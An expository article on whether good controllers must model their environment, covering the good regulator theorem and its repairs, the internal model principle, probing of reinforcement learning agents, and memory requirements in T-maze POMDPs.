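# Probing reinforcement learning agents to test whether capable controllers must model their world

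## What does it mean to say that an agent models its world?

An old claim in control theory and cognitive science holds that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. Its best-known source is the good regulator theorem, which the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in 1991. He said that the world is its own best model, and that a machine that keeps sensing and reacting can behave intelligently with no inner copy of its surroundings. Both sides can now examine capable controllers produced by reinforcement learning, a method of training programs by reward. Nobody wrote the inner workings of these controllers by hand, but researchers can record every number inside them.

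In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained one such controller to navigate virtual replicas of real houses. It sensed only its own movement, with no camera or sense of touch, and it had no built-in mapping module. It was rewarded for getting closer to a target and for reaching it. In houses it had never encountered, it reached the target 95.1% of the time. Whether it learned a map during training depends partly on what its memory contains and partly on what should count as a map.

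### Agents, hidden states and beliefs

Reinforcement learning describes control as a loop between an agent and an environment. The agent, called a "controller" or "regulator" in older work, receives observations and chooses actions. The environment state is the set of facts that, together with the agent's action, determines what happens next, or at least how likely each outcome is. An observation depends on the state and may reveal only part of it. The agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on that history.

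After each action the agent receives a number, the reward. Training starts with a policy that chooses actions more or less at random and adjusts it over many attempts, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Many methods also estimate a value function, the expected sum of future rewards from a given state or history, with distant rewards discounted so that they count for less. Neither a policy nor a value function predicts events. For example, an accurate value function might assign a corridor a value of 7.2 without specifying what lies at the end of it. Methods that learn only policies and values are called model-free. Model-based methods also learn or use a component that predicts the environment, so that the agent can try out actions in simulation first. The designers of a model-based agent know where its model is because they built it in, so the open question is whether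 model-free agents also model their environment.

What an agent needs to remember depends on how much of its environment it can observe. A chess program receives the whole board, so its environment is fully observable, and the current position is all it needs to choose a move. In a partially observable environment, or partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the current observation leaves out something relevant, which the history may supply. Agents for such environments usually learn during training what to keep in a recurrent memory, which is a fixed-length list of numbers that the network recomputes at every step from the previous list and the new observation.

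A small robot in a corridor makes this concrete. The corridor has six cells in a row, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, with doors at cells 2, 4 and 5 and blank wall elsewhere. The robot's sensor distinguishes only "door" from "wall". Its job is to deliver a parcel at cell 4, and it starts in a cell picked at random. An ideal reasoner in its place would maintain a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state given the whole history. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the standard two-step rule for updating it. If *b* is the old belief, *a* the action and *o* the new observation, the new belief *b′* is

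*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *p*(*o* | *s′*) × Σₛ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum on the right gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front then weights each state by how well it fits the observation, and the sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. Suppose the robot first senses a door. Cells 2, 4 and 5 now have probability 1/3 each. It rolls one cell to the right, which shifts the three candidates to 3, 5 and 6. If it senses a door again, it must be at cell 5. If it senses a wall, it is equally likely to be at 3 or 6, and one more step to the right will show which, because cell 4 has a door and the corridor ends after cell 6.

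Watching the robot can't show whether it does anything like this calculation internally. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a separate and usually small decoder. They run the trained agent, record its memory at many moments along with the true value of some variable, and train the decoder to recover the variable from the memory while keeping the agent frozen. If the decoder succeeds on new data, that class of probe can decode the variable. Wijmans and colleagues did this for collisions, which their agent has no sensor for. A linear classifier applied to the agent's memory distinguished collisions from clear moves with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

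### Five senses of having a model

People who claim that an agent "has a model" may mean any of the following:

1. An observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment.
2. The agent's memory contains information about the environment state.
3. A simple decoder can read that information.
4. The agent uses the information in choosing what to do.
5. The agent can predict the effects of actions it has not taken.

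The list runs roughly from weak to strong, and a thermostat can meet everything on it except prediction. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, considered one that turns the heat on a degree below the set temperature and off a degree above it. McCarthy ascribed to it only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and thought the ascription legitimate, though nobody needs it to understand thermostats. Suppose the thermostat works by a metal strip that bends with the temperature. The bend carries information about the room, anyone with a ruler can read it, and the device uses it to open and close the heating circuit. But the thermostat doesn't predict, because nothing in it corresponds to how cold the room would get by morning with the heating off.

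It gets this far with a simple mechanism because it senses the one fact it needs. When the important facts are hidden, an agent can model its world in some of the five meanings of the phrase but not in others.

An observer can interpret almost any agent as modelling its world. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define such an interpretation precisely. The observer assigns to each internal state of the agent a set of environment states, which represents what the agent takes to be possible. When the agent acts, receives a sensor value and changes its internal state, the new state's set must include every environment state that could have followed from the old set. They prove that any agent able to keep itself and its environment within an acceptable range can be interpreted this way, with the real environment as its model. Their examples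 range from a doorstop, whose "belief" never changes because it has only one internal state, to a detective, whose attributed beliefs change with every clue. A corridor robot that has to park at the right-hand end is close to the doorstop, since it can roll right forever and needs no memory. Once it is parked, an observer may credit it with the true belief that it is at cell 6, yet nothing inside the robot would be different if it were at cell 2. Virgo and colleagues accept this and hold that the model depends partly on the observer.

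For the delivery robot, parking at the end is no use. Suppose it stores a raw log of its readings and moves. The entry "door, right, door" fixes its position at cell 5, so the information is present, but a reader of a long log has to replay the moves to extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the same point with intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure, mutual information, the messages reveal a great deal about the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To everyone else they are noise. Their alternative measure fixes a set *V* of predictors that the reader may use, and asks how much better the best member of *V* predicts the variable with the data than without it:

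*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y* | nothing) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*_V is the lowest average prediction error, in log-probability, that any predictor in *V* achieves. If *V* contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. If *V* contains only linear predictors with Gaussian noise of fixed size, the result is proportional to the *R*² of linear regression. The important difference for probing is that processing data can increase usable information, as decryption does, but can never increase the data's mutual information with anything else. An agent's memory therefore cannot contain more Shannon information about the state than its history does, though the information may be easier to use. For example, a robot that turns its log into six probabilities, one for each cell, adds no Shannon information but makes its position easy to read.

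Whether information can be decoded therefore always depends on the class of decoders. A linear probe would find the position in the six numbers but probably miss it in the log. A large enough neural network could work out the position by replaying the log itself, but this would prove only that the log contained the information.

Even if a probe can decode the robot's position from its memory, the robot may not use it, because its motor circuits might take their input from another part of memory. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of concepts of representation across several disciplines, raises this possibility for brains, where information in a convenient format plays no role in producing behaviour if it never leaves the area that holds it. Philosophers who work on neural networks have made use a requirement in their definitions of representation. *Representation in large language models*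 (2025) discusses one by Harding, under which a system must use the information its activations carry to perform the task in question. The natural way to test this is to wait until the robot is at cell 5 and about to roll left, then overwrite the position in its memory with cell 3. If the robot uses that memory, it will roll right. Damaging the memory is a less precise test. When Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, disturbed the most informative dimensions of a maze-solving agent's activity, its navigation deteriorated sharply. This is evidence that the agent used the information in those dimensions, though the disturbance could also have done harm by upsetting something else stored in the same place.

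An agent may rely on information in a format that no linear probe can decode, so the list above is only roughly in order of strength.

Predicting the results of moves is a different kind of task from tracking position. Once the robot tracks its position, a fixed table is enough for the delivery job: roll right from cells 1 to 3, stop at 4, roll left from 5 and 6. The robot's memory must correctly register the results of moves it makes, but it need not contain anything about moves it never makes, and the robot cannot compare two routes before setting out. If the delivery address changes, the table is useless. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the term "world model" only for something the table lacks, an approximation, with bounded error, of the transition function. This function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.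 They explicitly contrast their definition with work that uses the term for a representation of the state alone. They claim that the agent's policy encodes a world model, which an outsider could extract, but not that the agent consults it to plan. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) has a more demanding definition, which requires an internal model of the hidden state, of how observations arise from it, and of how actions change it.

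### A definition for neural networks

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) is the most careful attempt to define the term for trained networks. It uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world *W* is a real living room, the input *X* is what the camera records, *Z* is a layer of activations inside the network, and the output *Y* drives the motors. The candidate model *M* is the robot's position on a floor plan, which is much simpler than the room. The activations contain the world model *M* if some function *g* from *Z* to *M* always gives the position that one would mark on the plan by looking at the room. In practice, a good approximation is enough.

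Both *g* and the function from the room to the plan must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions for *g*. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because one could pick any *g* and call its output the model. Three further conditions rule out less obvious trivial cases.

A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the input. The thermostat fails this test, and more impressive systems may fail it too. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that a long enough series of single measurements from a dynamical system usually contains a faithful image of the whole system, so a network that appears to have reconstructed hidden dynamics may have been given them in its input.

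A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function could recover it from the agent's output. In the corridor, the robot's next move reveals whether it is to the left or right of cell 4, so finding that fact in its memory would be unsurprising. Finding its exact cell there would be more informative, because the next move doesn't reveal it.

A representation inside a network is "causal" if some varying aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way. One example is a network trained to continue Amazon reviews one character at a time, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones.

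Of the five senses listed, this definition mainly requires decodability by a simple function, and its causal condition adds use. It is far stricter than interpretation by an observer but does not require prediction, since Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to future work. They also refuse to infer a model from good performance, pointing out that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly from a lookup table, which it would be unhelpful to call a model of the game. Richens and colleagues instead require a model to capture the effects of actions, and they infer it from behaviour alone. The two definitions appeared in the same year, and an agent can meet one without meeting the other. The delivery robot, with its six numbers and fixed table, meets only Li and colleagues' definition, while a gigantic lookup table that chose well for a wide enough range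 of goals would meet only Richens and colleagues'.

### Sliding between the senses

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell relays a comparison by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas of three models of the solar system. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can also show their relative positions tomorrow. Only a simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. All three are models, so people arguing over whether a network "has a model" won't settle the question if one side means something like the map and the other something like the simulator.

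This confusion is common. Li and colleagues report watching heated conversations in which it was unclear what the participants disagreed about. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the same confusion between fields: vision researchers may judge a world model by how realistic its generated images look, and reinforcement learning researchers by whether it improves performance on a task, so strong results by one standard cannot be compared with results by the other.

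The claim that good controllers must contain models is especially prone to this confusion, because its weakest version is close to trivially true and its strongest would be a remarkable fact about intelligence. A defender can prove that every successful controller can be interpreted as having beliefs, and then write as if every successful controller could foresee the consequences of its choices. The doorstop example is enough to show that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Critics make the opposite mistake when they show that an agent does no planning and conclude that it doesn't keep track of its surroundings. Both mistakes are easy to make with the blind navigator's collision probe, which shows that the agent's memory contains a record of bumps that a linear decoder can read. An agent could have such a record, and steer by it, without being able to predict which moves would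 end in a wall.

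## What does the good regulator theorem prove?

People usually cite Conant and Ashby's (1970) *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* for the claim that good controllers contain models. Its theorem concerns a regulator that acts once and has no memory. Conant and Ashby wanted to show engineers that building a model is compulsory and to give brain science a theoretical foundation, but they proved much less. Most of the interest lies in what later authors had to add to get a result about models.

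### The proof

The proof involves three variables. *S* is the state of the system being regulated. It acts as a disturbance that the regulator cannot change, and it takes one of several values with fixed probabilities. *R* is the regulator's response. Together, *R* and *S* determine the outcome, *Z* = *ψ*(*R*, *S*). One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle and the wind vary, the hunter responds, and the shot hits or misses.

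A regulator succeeds, by their definition, if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out. Conant and Ashby also considered measuring success by whether the outcome falls in a set of good outcomes, or by its average distance from a target. They preferred entropy because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish caught in a trawl.

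In this example, a room has a unit that can heat, cool or stay off. The table gives the room's temperature in degrees Celsius for each setting and each kind of weather.

| | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Off | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| Cool | 8 | 14 | 20 |

Suppose the three kinds of day are equally common. A controller leaves the unit off on mild days and cools on hot ones, but on cold days it chooses "heat" or "off" at random with equal probability. The room is then at 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and at 14 with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. (These probabilities match a worked example in Harwood's 2024 *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.) Heating more often on cold days lowers the entropy, because it moves probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. In general, if outcome *a* is at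 least as likely as outcome *b*, moving an amount *δ* of probability from *b* to *a* changes the entropy at the rate log[(*p_b* − *δ*)/(*p_a* + *δ*)], which is negative. If the controller always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero.

The main lemma is that an optimal regulator always gets the same outcome from the same state of the system, so each value of *S* leads to a single value of *Z*.

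The lemma still allows some randomness. If the cooling cuts out on mild days, "cool" and "off" both give 20 degrees, and a controller could choose between them at random without raising the entropy. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. They replace each random choice with a fixed one, which leaves a function *h* that assigns one response to each state of the system. The theorem is therefore that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a deterministic function of *S*. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions as seen through the mapping *h*.

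In the heated room example, calling the mapping a "model" seems reasonable. It sends cold to "heat", mild to "off" and hot to "cool", so anyone who sees the unit's setting can tell whether the weather is cold, mild or hot.

### A mapping that holds nothing

Now put the same unit in a deep cellar.

| | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Off | 12 | 12 | 12 |
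| Cool | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The only policy that brings the entropy to zero is leaving the unit off. The mapping *h* then sends all three kinds of weather to the same response. This regulator satisfies the theorem, even though its setting carries no information about the weather and a unit with a severed cable would do equally well.

Conant and Ashby say in their summary that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which would require different states to have different counterparts. They prove only that there is a function, which could be constant, giving every state the same counterpart. They knew that "model" was hard to define. They move from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, and then to a subway map on which only the connections are right, without finding a boundary between models and everything else. They also remark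 that one could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions, but they thought their own definition identified a case worth stating.

Richens and colleagues don't regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model, since the policy could assign the same action to every state. Virgo and colleagues point out that the "every" in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper is also wrong, because a regulator that makes harmless random choices is just as successful and the theorem doesn't cover it. Conant and Ashby concede this in their comments on the proof.

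Wentworth (2021) raises a different objection in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The original paper's introduction describes a disturbance that reaches the regulator and the system by separate routes, but the proof lets the response depend directly on *S*, so the regulator already has the facts it is supposed to model. A device that copies its input to its output would count as a model of a system of any complexity. In the corridor example, this would be like telling the robot its cell number at every step and then concluding that it has a map.

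Entropy is also a poor stand-in for success. A furnace that heats the room to 177 degrees in any weather ties with the controller that keeps it at 20. (Harwood credits the example, a thermostat that holds a room at 350°F, to Daniel Scholten.) Minimising entropy also makes the right response on one day depend on what happens on other days. Suppose that cold days always end at 14 degrees and hot days at 26, and that on mild days the controller can choose either. It should pick 14 if cold days are more common than hot ones and 26 if they are rarer, because that concentrates more probability on one outcome. This example contradicts Harwood's claim that changing the probabilities of *S* never changes the optimal regulator, and Conant and Ashby themselves note that *h* changes with the statistics of the system. In contrast, an agent that maximises expected reward in a single decision can treat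 each observation separately.

The theorem also doesn't fit ordinary control engineering very well. A commenter on Harwood's later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that the setup doesn't include time and the regulator never sees the outcome, so it excludes a room thermostat, which regulates well without modelling or learning anything. Harwood agreed that it is a toy model. Conant and Ashby had considered feedback but thought it an inferior method. A cow's brain has a reflex that generates heat when the blood cools, but some variation always remains because the blood has to cool first. If the cow senses cold air on its skin, it can respond before its temperature falls. Conant and Ashby say the theorem covers both arrangements, though the relation between regulator and system is weaker with feedback.

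The theorem guarantees a model in only one of the five senses, that an observer can interpret the regulator's responses as standing for states of the system. The responses sometimes also carry information about those states, as in the heated room, but the cellar shows that they need not.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth rebuilds the theorem in stages. The regulator no longer sees *S*. It receives data *X*, such as a few sensor readings, which may leave *S* uncertain, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. Given data *x*, its best response is the *r* that maximises

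Σₛ *P*(*s* | *x*) *U*(*r*, *s*)

where *U*(*r*, *s*) is the average utility of response *r* in state *s*. The data enter this sum only through *P*(*S* | *x*), the posterior, which is the belief of an ideal reasoner who has seen *x*. Two sets of readings that lead to the same posterior pose the same problem, so a regulator without pointless variation responds to them in the same way. Its response is a function of the posterior.

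Wentworth left open whether this also holds for entropy, where the choices for different observations affect each other. Harwood proved that it does. A regulator that chooses randomly between two responses produces a mixture of two outcome distributions. If the distributions differ, the mixture has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of the two responses would give lower entropy if used every time. The same reasoning rules out giving different responses to two observations with the same posterior, unless the difference has no effect on the outcome.

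The regulator now has to cope with hidden facts, but the result still concerns only its behaviour. It acts *as if* it computed the posterior and then chose a response. A lookup table from sensor readings to moves could behave the same way without computing any probabilities, and Harwood stresses that such theorems describe inputs and outputs, not internal structure. The model is again an observer's interpretation, and the cellar's constant regulator still qualifies.

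Wentworth gets a result about the inside of the regulator by giving it a memory and splitting the data into two rounds. The regulator receives *X*, stores a summary *M*, and loses access to *X*. Then a second message *Y* arrives, which determines the game, meaning how much each response is worth in each state. The regulator must choose its response using only *M* and *Y*, and *M* must hold as little information as optimal play allows.

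For example, suppose that noisy readings leave the corridor robot unsure whether it is at cell 3 or cell 6, with probability *p* that it is at 3. It stores a summary and waits for a job offer. A job with risk level *c*, a number between 0 and 1, earns 1 − *c* if the robot is at cell 3 and loses *c* if it is at cell 6. Refusing earns nothing. The expected gain from accepting is

*p*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* = *p* − *c*

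so the robot should accept whenever *p* is greater than *c*.

If every job has *c* = 0.5, one bit of memory is enough, because the robot only has to store whether *p* is above one half. It can treat *p* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.9 alike. Once jobs with *c* = 0.75 are possible, it has to distinguish the two, since it should refuse such a job when *p* = 0.6 and accept it when *p* = 0.9. If *c* can be anything between 0 and 1, then for any two different values of *p* there is a possible job whose *c* lies between them. A memory that merged the two values would lead to a mistake on that job, so the robot has to store *p* itself.

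Wentworth's general proof has the same shape. A set of games is rich enough if, for any two different posteriors, at least one game has different optimal responses. Readings that lead to different posteriors must then leave different memories. Readings that lead to the same posterior call for the same response in every game, so recording the difference between them would waste storage. Therefore

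*M*(*x*) = *M*(*x′*) exactly when *P*(*S* | *x*) = *P*(*S* | *x′*)

and the contents of the memory match the possible posteriors one to one.

With only one game, nothing forces different posteriors to leave different memories. The regulator can work out its response as soon as *X* arrives and store only that. For the delivery robot this would be "left", "stop" or "right", and for the unit in the cellar it would be nothing at all. What forces the memory to hold a belief is not the difficulty of any one task but the variety of tasks that may follow. (Richens and colleagues later derived a predictive model from competence at many goals.)

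This version proves that the regulator has a model in two of the stronger senses. The memory contains information about the environment state, and the regulator uses it, because *M* is the only route from *X* to the response. Swapping one stored posterior for another would change the response in at least one game. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the information is easy to decode. *M* only has to match the posteriors one to one, so it could store *p* in scrambled form. The memory also doesn't have to predict the effects of actions, unless *S* includes facts about those effects.

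The conditions are also hard for a trained network to meet. Training rarely produces exactly optimal play, and the proof doesn't cover agents that are merely good. A recurrent network usually isn't penalized for filling its memory, so it may keep a raw log of its readings instead of a posterior. The regulator in the theorem also makes only one decision, so the theorem doesn't establish what an agent must remember when it acts repeatedly.

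### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more rigorous theorem, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1975 and 1976. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, describes it as filling the role intended for the good regulator theorem. The internal model principle distinguishes the plant, which is the thing under control, from the exosystem, an independent process that generates the targets and disturbances. For a heated room, the exosystem includes the weather and the schedule of desired temperatures. Francis and Wonham proved that a controller must contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics if it eventually removes all error for a whole class of targets and disturbances, and still does so when the plant differs slightly from what was expected.

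If a room loses heat at a constant 400 watts, a controller that heats in proportion to the error will let it settle somewhat below the target, because the controller supplies no heat when the error is zero. To hold the target exactly, the controller must keep supplying 400 watts at zero error, so it has to generate the signal for that heat internally. An integrator can do this by adding up past errors and holding the total once the error is zero. Its output then stays constant, which reproduces the dynamics of the constant heat loss. If the heat loss instead follows a daily sine wave, the controller needs an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period. An on-off thermostat has no integrator, and as Ruffini notes, it cycles around the target without ever settling there.

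Wonham later gave an abstract version, which the post *The Internal Model Principle* sets out without the algebra. It considers a controller and environment that stay within a set of good states, and it adds two conditions. First, no error signal reaches the controller while the system is in those states, so the controller's next state depends only on its current one. Second, anyone who watched the controller's states for long enough could work out the state of the whole system. The controller's current state therefore determines all its later states, and from those one can work out the state of the whole system, so each controller state corresponds to exactly one system state and the two evolve in step.

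The conclusion depends heavily on the conditions. A reinforcement learning agent seldom meets the condition that the controller runs on its own, because it usually keeps receiving observations and reacting to them even when it is doing well. The original theorem also applies only to linear systems whose rules don't change over time. Extensions to nonlinear systems need further assumptions and generally hold only near the desired behaviour.

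Where the principle applies, it is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's theorem. The controller's state contains information about the disturbance, which the controller uses to produce its output. The copy can even forecast the disturbance, but it cannot predict the effects of actions not taken, because the exosystem by definition never responds to the controller. For example, a model of how temperature changes between day and night doesn't predict what would happen if the controller switched the heating off.

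### Two theorems from 2025

The belief theorem of Virgo and colleagues needs almost no assumptions beyond success itself. An observer first chooses a good set, which consists of acceptable pairs of agent state and environment state. The agent counts as a good regulator if there is a regulating set *Q*, meaning a non-empty collection of good pairs that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then read the agent's beliefs directly from *Q*. In internal state *x*, the agent believes that the environment is in one of the states

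*ψ*(*x*) = { *y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *Q* }

A thermostat set to 20 degrees is a small example. The room warms by one degree per step when the heat is on and cools by one degree when it is off, and the thermostat switches off at 21 and on at 19. The thermostat and room then cycle through (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20). These four pairs form a regulating set, so an observer can say that the thermostat believes "19 or 20" when it is on and "20 or 21" when it is off. An ideal reasoner would know the temperature exactly after a reading of 20. The thermostat has no state in which to record this, but Virgo and colleagues permit such forgetting.

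The proof mostly restates the condition that the pair never leaves *Q* as the condition that each new belief includes every environment state that could have followed from the old one. The theorem therefore covers all good regulators in deterministic, step-by-step systems, but gives little information about any of them. For example, the unit in the cellar gets a single permanent belief, that the cellar is at 12 degrees. For this reason, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model. They suspect that beliefs become non-trivial when an agent is closely intertwined with its environment, but they don't yet have a way to measure this. The theorem shows that good regulators have models only in the sense that an observer can interpret them that way, not in any of the stronger senses.

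Ruffini tries to show that a successful regulator carries information about its world, and does so without assuming linear systems or known probabilities. The central quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A thousand zeros have low complexity, while a record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a thousand bits. Ruffini treats the world *W* and the regulator *R* as programs, records some output of the world with the regulator on and again with it off, and calls the drop in complexity Δ. The information that the two programs share is

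*M*(*W* : *R*) = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*)

which is the number of bits saved by describing them together. Now give every program a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of length. Given the simple output *x* observed with the regulator on, and the complexity of the output with it off, any particular pair then has probability

*P*(*W*, *R* | *x*) ≤ *C* · 2^(*M*(*W* : *R*) − Δ)

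for some constant *C*. The reasoning is that a world must be at least about as complex as the output it produces when left alone. A large Δ therefore requires a complex world, and a long joint description makes a pair improbable unless its two parts share a great deal. If Δ is 30 bits and a pair shares only 10, the bound is *C* times about one in a million.

The bound applies to one fully specified pair of regulator and world at a time, so it doesn't support Ruffini's conclusion that a large drop in complexity makes it exponentially unlikely that the two share little information. For example, a regulator for a camera pointed at a busy street could have "close the shutter" as its whole program. The camera's output would fall from many thousands of bits to a run of black frames, so Δ would be enormous, but a program of a few bits cannot share more than a few bits with anything. The bound is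 so small because each particular street is very improbable under the prior, but there are a vast number of possible streets and their probabilities add up.

When the shared information is large, the regulator contains information about the world in one sense. That information may concern the world's rules as well as its current state, and it may be anywhere in the regulator's program. The theorem does not show that a simple decoder could read the information or that the regulator uses it, and Ruffini says explicitly that the regulator need not contain a planner. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so Ruffini proposes running the system with the regulator on and then off, and estimating Δ with an ordinary file compressor. Researchers could easily do this with a trained agent, but a shutter would also pass the test.

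## Does an optimal controller have to track its full belief?

None of these theorems establishes what an agent must remember when it acts repeatedly and sees only part of its environment. A standard result in POMDP theory is that the belief, which assigns a probability to every environment state, is a sufficient statistic for control. An agent can therefore keep only its belief, forget the rest of its history, and still act optimally. This doesn't mean an optimal agent has to keep the full belief, and in one very simple maze it needs almost none of those probabilities.

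### Why the belief is enough

The rule for updating the corridor robot's belief ends by dividing the results by their sum, so that they add up to one. This sum is the probability of seeing the new observation after the action, and it depends on the history only through the old belief.

The proof works backwards from the last decision. With one decision left, an action's expected reward is its reward in each state, weighted by the belief, so nothing else about the history matters. With two decisions left, an action's value is its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the best final decision. The belief determines the first term. It also determines the probability of each next observation, and the update rule gives the belief that would follow, so the second term also depends only on the current belief. The same step extends the result to any number of decisions. If the task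 never ends, the result still holds because discounting makes the distant future negligible.

The argument uses only two properties of the belief. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give the name "information state" to any summary *Z* of the history *h* that has both:

- *Z* predicts reward as well as the history does: *E*[*R* | *h*, *a*] = *E*[*R* | *Z*, *a*]
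- *Z* predicts its own next value as well as the history does: *P*(*Z′* | *h*, *a*) = *P*(*Z′* | *Z*, *a*)

A proof by backward induction shows that the best policy based on an information state does as well as the best policy based on the whole history.

The classical results show how to build an optimal controller around a belief, but as *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) points out, they don't show that every optimal controller contains one. The belief is sufficient for optimal control, but so is the whole history, which is also an information state, and an optimal agent doesn't have to store everything it has ever seen.

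Some information states don't look like beliefs. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a machine that wears out while its condition is hidden. The operator can run it, or pay to stop and inspect it, and then repair or replace it. An information state for this problem is the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then. Someone who knew the rates of wear could turn this pair into a probability for each possible condition. But the operator can keep track of the pair without knowing those rates, and could learn when to inspect by trial and error.

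### Counting bits in a T-maze

The T-maze is a corridor that ends at a junction, with treasure in one of the two arms. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) defines a version in which the agent observes "up" or "down" in the first cell, which reveals the arm with the treasure. Every later cell of the corridor looks the same, and the junction has its own observation. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 4, while bumping into a wall or choosing the wrong arm gives −0.1. The discount factor is 0.98, so each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 2%.

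A corridor of length 50 has 51 positions, counting the first cell and the junction. With two possible layouts, there are 102 non-terminal states. Moves always succeed, so an agent with a perfect memory of its history knows exactly which state it is in. Under the optimal policy, the agent passes through each position once, and both layouts are equally common, so all 102 states are equally frequent. Exact knowledge of the state is therefore log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits, with 5.67 for the position and one for the layout.

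The optimal policy is to go right until the junction appears and then turn in the direction the first observation indicated. The agent only has to remember one bit to do this. It never needs to know how far along the corridor it is, because the best move is the same in every corridor cell and it can recognize the junction from its current observation.

This depends on the junction looking different from the rest of the corridor. If it looked the same, the agent would have to count its steps. Each of the 102 states would then require a different sequence of remaining moves, and an optimal agent would need all 6.67 bits. Changing that one observation, while keeping the maze and rewards the same, would therefore require the agent to track its full belief instead of almost none of it.

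Estimating values takes a different kind of memory. At position *x*, an agent that will turn the right way can expect a discounted reward of

*V*(*x*) = 4 × 0.98^(50 − *x*)

which is 1.46 in the first cell, 2.41 halfway along and 4 at the junction. An accurate estimate needs the position, because the discount depends on how many steps remain. But it doesn't need the layout, since the treasure is equally far away in both arms. The policy and the value estimate thus need opposite parts of the state. An agent that estimates a separate value for each action, as in Q-learning, needs both parts, because turning up at the junction is worth 4 in one layout and −0.1 in the other.

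| Task for the agent | Facts it needs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Act optimally, junction visible | Layout | 1 |
| Act optimally, junction looks like corridor | Position and layout | 6.67 |
| Estimate the value of each state | Position | 5.67 |
| Estimate the value of each action | Position and layout | 6.67 |

(The current observation supplies some of these facts at the two ends of the corridor.)

Lambrechts and colleagues note that action values generally require a richer summary of the history than the optimal policy does. In their experiments, they look for beliefs in recurrent networks trained on action values. Tracking its position can help such a network estimate those values, even when it doesn't need its position to choose where to go.

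A controller may be optimal without tracking its full belief. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a T-maze agent that can store only two observations and learns which ones to keep. Its best strategy is to keep the cue and let the corridor observations replace one another. In a small maze with a reward of 1, the true values of the three corridor cells are *γ*³, *γ*² and *γ*, where *γ* is the discount factor. The agent can't tell the cells apart, so it assigns all three their average value. With *γ* = 0.9, it values the first cell at 0.81 instead of 0.73. Its policy is still optimal because the error never changes which action looks best.

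Forgetting the position even helped agents generalize to longer mazes. Agents that forgot it, after training on a maze of length 16, solved one of length one million every time. Agents that stored the last 16 observations, enough for the training maze, failed on the longer one.

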